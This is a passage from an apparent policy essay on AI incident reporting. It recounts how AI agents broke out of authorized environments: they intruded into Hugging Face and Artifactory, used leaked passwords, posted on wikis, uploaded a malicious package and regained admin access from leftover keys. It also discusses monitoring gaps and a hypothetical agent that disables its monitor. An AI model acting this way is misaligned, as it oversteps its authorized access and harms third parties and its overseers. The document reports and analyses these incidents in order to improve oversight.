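Critics thought the terms ruled out real independence. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the exercise to a crash investigation after someone has destroyed the wreckage, Nolan reported. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that groups like METR depend on developers for future access. Both objections apply mostly to what the researchers had agreed to leave out. METR had more than a thousand full records of how the agents behaved, and it contradicted OpenAI's first account of that behavior. The only public accounts of what OpenAI's staff knew, and when,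 still come from OpenAI and from insiders who spoke to Reuters.

The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the researchers' conclusions. Readers of a redacted incident report usually have to trust the company that redacted it, but this assurance came from someone who had seen the full version. That arrangement would be worth copying in a law.

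Anthropic later agreed to broader terms. METR may look at records from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The work runs for eight weeks and can be extended by agreement. Criticism of OpenAI's terms may have influenced the agreement, though Anthropic had announced talks with METR before those terms were public.

### Letters, subpoenas and an inquiry in California

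After the Hugging Face intrusion, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Once the wiki story was out, Ryan said the company had declined to answer. OpenAI did file a report on the wiki with the European Commission, and Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether it had stonewalled Congress while answering the Commission. Unlike a letter from members of Congress, European law can require a company to answer.

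Casar's exchange with Anthropic produced somewhat more. He wrote on 10 August, and Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a second letter on 2 September, he called the reply insufficient (Casar, 2026). Anthropic had not released the logs he wanted. It had also not told him how often its models had left their authorized environments in the past year, or whether it could confirm that there were only three incidents. He set a new deadline of 15 September.

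The company's post of 9 September answered the last of those questions by disclosing a fourth incident. It also reported the follow-up experiments that Casar had asked about. Anthropic might have published all this anyway, as its review was already under way. But the letter did put a list of unanswered questions on the public record, so others could check later disclosures against it. Ryan had promised hearings if the Democrats won the House in November. They won, and take control in January 2027.

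State attorneys general can compel answers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the OpenAI hack. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and some weeks later Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena, according to The Next Web. The preservation demand may prove the most useful of these steps, because SB 53 doesn't require a developer to keep its records after an incident.

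In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The companies' answers normally become public only if a case goes to court or the agency publishes its findings, so these inquiries have so far mostly given more officials access to the facts.

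### What is still unpublished

Several affected services remain unnamed. The agents used accounts at four services during the Hugging Face intrusion, and OpenAI's August report appears to describe two of these services. It names Modal, a cloud company where the agents took over a customer's program, and calls the other "Organization 1". The agents only read data in the remaining two accounts, which the report's section on third parties doesn't mention. In July, OpenAI referred to a few more accounts that agents had used in other tests.

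Nobody has a complete list of the websites on which OpenAI's agents left messages. Anthropic has not named the organizations its models broke into, and has said it can't release most of the records without exposing those organizations. It has published one record, of the model that uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. As Forlini noted, OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave its agents. Those instructions would help outsiders judge how far the test encouraged the attack.

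Some of this silence is reasonable, because a small company whose weak password let an agent in would gain nothing from being named publicly, and attackers might target it next. But that is no reason to withhold the information from the victims themselves. Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, said on 9 September that OpenAI had not contacted him. OpenAI had promised in July to keep notifying the owners of services on which its agents had used accounts. It did not directly answer when Reuters asked whether it was contacting the owners of these sites. Anthropic reported in September that it had notified every affected party.

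### Repairs, further discoveries and copying

Publication had little to do with the first repairs. Hugging Face fixed its flaws before publishing its notice on 16 July, and JFrog learned about the weaknesses in Artifactory privately. OpenAI had also stopped the test after its own alert. Publication did help other defenders. Elastic, a security company, matched the stages in Hugging Face's account to detection rules that its customers could turn on. It also called the attack's path familiar and wrote that its existing rules covered this type of behaviour.

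Disclosure had a much larger effect on further discoveries. Hugging Face's notice and OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found break-ins that nobody had noticed for months. Casar said nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested that its own systems would otherwise have caught them. Publishing the wiki edits then let outsiders look for more. Within five days, six investigators or groups had found other sites, and all those who spoke to Reuters put the number above ten. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Fortune reported that the list was still growing.

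Many of them took text or usernames from the German wiki and searched for the same strings elsewhere. The strings served as indicators of compromise, although nobody had released them for that purpose. A report that mentioned only "unauthorized activity on a third-party website" would have been safe to publish but useless for this search. An agency that removes such details from incident reports before release should expect fewer discoveries of this kind.

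It is unclear whether any human attacker has copied the agents' methods. OpenAI's August report describes the flaws in Artifactory in enough detail to help an attacker. By then OpenAI had worked with JFrog to test the fixes, but organizations that hadn't updated their own copies of the software would still have been exposed, as many PHP users were. A copycat might be hard to recognize, because the agents relied partly on leaked passwords and other ordinary techniques.

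One case of copying did happen inside OpenAI. On 19 July, agents built on a different unreleased model came across key material and code that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, and that OpenAI had not yet found and removed. They used these files, rather than a published report, to regain administrator access.

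## Whether confidentiality produces more and franker reports

OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their agents' 2026 intrusions without any promise of secrecy. Supporters of confidential reporting still expect companies to report more incidents, sooner and more honestly, if outsiders can't read the reports. Some supporters would also keep the reports from officials who can punish the company.

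People who argue that confidentiality produces more and franker reports often conflate three promises. Confidentiality means the agency keeps a report from outsiders. Anonymity means nobody, or at least no enforcer, can tell who filed it. Immunity means the authorities won't punish the reporter for what the report describes. SB 53 offers a developer only confidentiality, because Cal OES knows who filed and can send the report to the Attorney General. Most of the evidence comes from reporting systems that combined several of these protections, so it rarely shows which one mattered.

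### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

Bommasani and colleagues cited the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as a precedent for AI. The system grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 in December 1974. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a United Airlines incident that October had foreshadowed the crash, but United had told only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and disciplines pilots, set up a reporting programme in 1975. It soon asked NASA to run one instead, because it recognized that its own enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting" it, the agency said in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

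Suppose a pilot misreads a chart and flies at the wrong altitude. She sends NASA a report, and two analysts screen it within five working days. One of them may phone her for details. NASA then removes her name and address, sends her back the strip of the form they were on as proof of filing, and destroys the original. If the report is useful enough, NASA adds a version without identifying details to a database that anyone can search.

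The strip matters if the FAA finds out about the mistake some other way. The FAA may still record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend her licence if four conditions are met: the violation was inadvertent; it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence; she has had no other violation in the past five years; and she reported it to NASA within ten days.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, by which time it had collected more than two million. These numbers are hard to interpret, though they are often taken as proof that confidentiality works. NASA's 2025 *Supporting Statement* gives an expected yearly total of about 126,000 reports, including 107,100 that airlines forward from their own reporting systems. So about 85% of the reports come from people who had already told their employer. Nobody knows how many mistakes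 go unreported, and there is no similar system without the protections to compare with.

NASA predicts that removing the protections would cause a significant loss of safety data. That seems likely, since a pilot gives up nothing by filing a report and might save her licence. But the waiver of penalties may motivate her more than the confidentiality does.

The reports lead to repairs. By the end of 2023, NASA had sent 7,436 safety alerts. After one of them, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. However, NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, and it hasn't always had the staff to use what it receives. InvestigateWest reported in an older article that analysts read every report but fully processed only 20%.

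Under ASRS, NASA conceals the reporter's identity from the regulator and publishes much of what the reporter wrote, whereas California knows who filed each report and withholds most of its contents. The table also includes the federal order on automated vehicles, under which the government publishes most of what companies file.

| | ASRS | Order on automated vehicles | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individuals, voluntarily | Companies, under an order | Developers, under a law |
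| Can enforcers learn from the report who filed it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can the public read individual reports? | Selected ones, without names | Yes, except for up to three fields | No |
| Does filing protect against penalties for the event? | Yes, on four conditions | No | No |

### Medical error reporting

American states have tried both public and confidential reporting of hospital errors, which allows a more direct comparison. For *Error reporting and disclosure systems*, Weissman, Annas, Epstein and colleagues (2005) asked hospital leaders about both, interviewing executives from 203 hospitals in 2002 and 2003, according to HealthDay. Massachusetts and Colorado required reports and allowed some publication; Pennsylvania and Florida required reports but kept them confidential; Georgia and Texas had no mandatory system.

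*Mandatory error reporting systems concern hospitals* reports that 69% of the hospital leaders surveyed thought a mandatory system that shared information with the public discouraged staff from reporting incidents inside the hospital. In addition, 79% thought it encouraged lawsuits, and 73% expected it to have no effect or a negative effect on patient safety. Leaders in states with confidential systems also said they were more likely to report certain incidents than leaders in states with public systems.

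This supports the case for confidentiality, but the study measured opinions and intentions, not how many errors hospitals reported. Executives also have an obvious reason to dislike publicity, since they would have to face the newspapers. With only two states of each kind, some other difference between them could also explain the answers. Over 90% of the leaders said their hospital would report a serious injury to the state, and far fewer said it would report a minor one. If they are right, confidentiality could increase reporting most for minor events, but SB 53 covers only very serious ones.

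Hospital leaders' dislike of publicity may also fade. Health Business Group's *Encouraging error reporting* (2005) noted that 22% of leaders in states with public reporting accepted publishing the hospital's name, compared with 4 to 6% elsewhere. Those leaders may have got used to publicity, or hospitals in those states may have been more tolerant to begin with. *Mandatory error reporting worries hospital leaders* quotes Weissman and colleagues as mentioning some evidence that hospitals grow more accepting of transparency with experience.

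Doctors and nurses often fear punishment, but they also have reasons for not reporting that confidentiality would not remove. In a survey at a hospital in Kuwait, *Medical errors*, 54.7% of participants said they did not report errors. They blamed the organization's culture (56.5%), lack of knowledge (47.6%) and complicated forms (38.1%). *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents*, a review of many such studies, cites an Australian survey in which more than half of the doctors said the form took too long or the incident was too trivial.

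A legal duty to report doesn't solve the problem either. Croatian hospitals must report harmful events, but *Culture of Blame* found that only 49 of 63 filed full reports for 2014, and that together they reported just 17 events of the most serious kind. *Patient Safety and Quality* (2008), a US government handbook for nurses, describes the view of the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, that people who are forced to report may also leave out details. A law like SB 53 carries this risk because a two-sentence report can satisfy it.

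### The Standing General Order on automated vehicles

Since June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, has required car companies to report crashes if a self-driving or advanced driver assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. Advanced driver assistance steers and brakes the car, but a person must supervise. Of the three cases, this is the closest to AI incident reporting, because companies have a legal duty to report on the behaviour of their own automated products.

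NHTSA publishes crash reports by default. Under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company may claim only three fields as confidential business information: the version of the automated system, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. Failing to report can cost $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

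The amended order took effect on 16 June 2025. It made reports fewer and slower but largely kept the secrecy rules that had been in place since 2021.

| | Before | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with a death or hospital treatment | One day, with an update within ten | Five days, with an update the next month if there is important news |
| Minor crash of a self-driving vehicle | Always reportable | Reportable if damage exceeds $1,000, or the vehicle hit something or crashed alone |
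| Driver-assistance crash whose only listed result is a tow | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Month without crashes | Company must confirm it | No filing |
| Several companies know of one crash | Each reports | One report is enough unless they have different information |

Dropping the monthly confirmation makes it easier for a company to hide a crash, because it can now stay silent instead of filing a false statement that it had nothing to report.

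NHTSA explains in its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff on call at weekends, while its own follow-up often took several days to begin. It also found that most companies contacted it directly right after a particularly noteworthy crash, without waiting to file, so the prospect of publication evidently didn't deter them from telling the agency.

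### What companies withhold, and what outsiders found

NHTSA expects about 9,600 filings a year, including updates, from roughly 110 companies, but almost all of the withheld narratives are Tesla's. Electrek calculated in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla withholds the narrative in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. Tesla files about 85% of these reports, so the public can't read most of the narratives.

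Outsiders have still learned a good deal from the other fields. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla's secrecy, compared the place, time and vehicle in each report with local news. By mid-October 2026 it had matched nine fatal crashes that the press had covered as ordinary accidents. In Moraine, Ohio, news outlets wrote that "a sedan" had killed a motorcyclist. The federal data showed that the vehicle was a Tesla Model X with driver assistance on. These matches don't prove that the software caused any of the nine crashes, but investigators and families can now ask whether it did.

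Tesla was also the only operator of self-driving vehicles to withhold all of its crash narratives until May 2026, when it released the text for all 17 of its robotaxi crashes. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* found that other drivers had caused many of them, often by running into a stopped car. In two cases, a remote human operator took over and drove the car into a fence or a barricade. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* also highlighted those two. The withheld narratives contained some embarrassing facts and a larger number that made Tesla look better.

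The release also allows a rough test of frankness. If confidentiality makes companies write more, Tesla's narratives should be unusually detailed. In Electrek's version, each is one to four sentences long, while the site describes the published accounts from Waymo and other operators as detailed and several paragraphs long. The comparison is weak, because Tesla may have changed the wording when it refiled the reports and Electrek may have shortened it. Still, it doesn't support the idea that companies write more when they expect their reports to stay confidential.

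Confidentiality also did not make Tesla report crashes promptly. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it was investigating numerous crash reports that the company had filed several months or more after the crashes.

Some reports are late because the company did not know about the crash, not because it was reluctant to report it. A company does not have to report a crash until it has notice of it. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes how Ford learned of one fatal crash from social media after two weeks and of another from federal investigators after a month. Ford collected data from its cars, but for other purposes. Consumer Reports wants any company that can monitor its vehicles to be required to find and report crashes. It also wants NHTSA to rarely, if ever, treat crash narratives as confidential.

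The order has no confidential predecessor, so nobody can say whether companies would have reported more in confidence. It shows that large companies will file thousands of reports that they know the public will read. But they have less choice about reporting than an AI developer does, because a crash usually leaves a damaged car, a police record and a witness. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency checks for missing reports against police records, news stories and consumer complaints. The agency also declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. Near misses are the events that ASRS collects best and that outsiders are least likely to notice.

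### Public AI incident databases

For AI systems in general, the public record of incidents consists mostly of databases compiled by volunteers and researchers. Incident numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached 1,697 by September 2026 (*Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*). *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared it with a similar collection, AIAAIC. In May 2024, the AI Incident Database held 657 entries and AIAAIC held 905. Both databases accept submissions from anyone, review them before publication, and offer no incentive to report.

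AI incident databases depend heavily on the news. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings to the SEC, warns that these databases miss unreported incidents and contain too many about large, English-speaking companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that the bias also changes over time, because public interest in AI brings in more reports but journalists lose interest in a type of failure once it becomes routine. The paper suggests that under-reporting is probably the much larger effect.

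The entries also lack the material an engineer would need. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), they don't contain activity logs, details of the system or information about the tools an agent used. Aviation databases draw on professional investigations, but the AI databases have no investigators, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). A confidential report to an agency could fill this gap, but only if the law required such material. The EU's Code of Practice requires it, but SB 53 doesn't.

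Secrecy inside companies is one cause of the gaps in incident reporting. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected cases of deceptive AI behaviour from posts on X. It suggested that professional developers who saw such behaviour at work might be unable to share the transcripts because of confidentiality rules.

### What would make AI developers report

There is little direct evidence on whether confidentiality produces more and franker reports. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) draws on consultations with 42 AI risk and safety professionals about how they tracked incidents and what information they needed. Their answers are useful for designing a public database, but they don't show whether a developer's lawyers would approve a longer report if it stayed confidential.

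In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice copy of the form failed to load. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the company itself reported this to the government. The White House then declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing a process for doing so. Anthropic's disclosure is evidence against the view that companies report only in confidence. But the State Department already had the 20 applications in its records, so staying silent would have been risky.

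Developers also can't report incidents they haven't noticed, even if confidentiality makes them feel safe to report. *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases. It also describes a dataset from the research group Transluce that moved the earliest known activity by stray agents from May 2026 back to March, and possibly to November 2025. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that mandatory reporting brought none of the recent incidents to public attention.

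Several proposals borrow from aviation without relying on secrecy alone. *Beyond Training* (2026) endorses an argument by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis that the EU should separate AI incident reporting from liability and create independent investigators. The paper predicts that otherwise companies will suppress reports or regulators will politicize them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites an EU aviation regulation that combines a duty to report with non-punitive treatment and the removal of names. A legislature could therefore require reports and still protect the people who make them. Neither paper measures how much such rules increase reporting.

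### What secrecy costs

Even if confidentiality brings in more reports, fewer people can use each one. As a made-up example, suppose 100 incidents occur that other developers could learn from. If reports are public, developers file 60 and competitors act on half of them, which prevents 30 repeats. If reports are confidential, developers file 90, and the agency has to get competitors to act on a third of them to prevent the same number. A rise in reporting is therefore not enough to justify secrecy. Under SB 53, which has no procedure for warning competitors, the share of reports they act on could be close to zero.

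Outside checks would also disappear. Electrek could find the nine crashes because NHTSA published something about each, and it could criticize NHTSA for accepting Tesla's claims because the blank fields were visible. Someone who suspects that Cal OES has ignored a report can't check, because even the report's existence is secret. If an agency is short of staff, as NASA was, reports can sit unread for years without anyone outside knowing.

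Pressure from customers is harder to measure. A company choosing between two AI models might well prefer the developer with fewer incidents, but it currently can't tell which one that is. Publication also has a drawback, because the developer that looks hardest for misbehaviour will have the most to report. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the same problem with counts of banned accounts, which rise when a company invests more in detection.

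### Pilots, nurses and large companies

The strongest evidence for confidentiality concerns people whose position is very different from a frontier developer's. A pilot who reports a mistake is protecting her livelihood. The maximum penalty under SB 53, $1 million, is less than 0.2% of a large frontier developer's yearly revenue. Such a company probably worries more about lawsuits, customers and its share price. Keeping reports from the public eases some of those worries, but the company also has lawyers to review each sentence, so its reports may still be guarded.

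ASRS also excludes accidents. Its record covers errors that ended harmlessly, whereas SB 53 mainly covers events that have already done harm. The United States investigates aircraft crashes publicly. The better lesson from aviation may be to publish accounts of serious AI incidents and offer confidentiality for near misses.

Anonymity is also harder to protect when few people report. One developer among five is much harder to hide than one pilot among 106,087 reports in a year. NASA can destroy its original reports because it doesn't have to check whether anyone has broken a reporting law. If Cal OES did the same, it would destroy evidence that the state might need.

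Confidentiality should have less effect on the number of reports when the law requires them. Almost every report in a voluntary system depends on the reporter's goodwill, while the number filed under a mandate should depend more on the definition of an incident, the penalties and the chance of getting caught. Confidentiality could still persuade a developer to report a borderline case or include more detail. That is a reasonable hope, but neither the pilots nor the hospital executives provide evidence for it, and CIRCIA's protections haven't yet been tested on mandatory reports.

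A closer comparison might be the aviation safety team described in the Federal Register (2025), in which members of the industry voluntarily report hazards that affect several companies. The notice describes how the team works but gives no results.

The findings about pilots may apply better to people who work for AI developers. An engineer at Larkfield who sees an agent switch off its monitor could lose her job for reporting it, like a pilot, and may know something the company would prefer not to report. An independent body could take her account, remove her name and combine it with others. It would need to take care that she couldn't still be identified, since only three or four people might have been able to see the event.

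Users of AI agents are more numerous and can hide more easily. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue for independent reporting because people now run capable open models on their own machines, where no developer monitors them. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If an agent like that got out of control at a small accounting firm, the only person able to report it might be an employee who had set it up without permission. Protection from punishment would probably matter more to her than keeping the report out of the newspapers.
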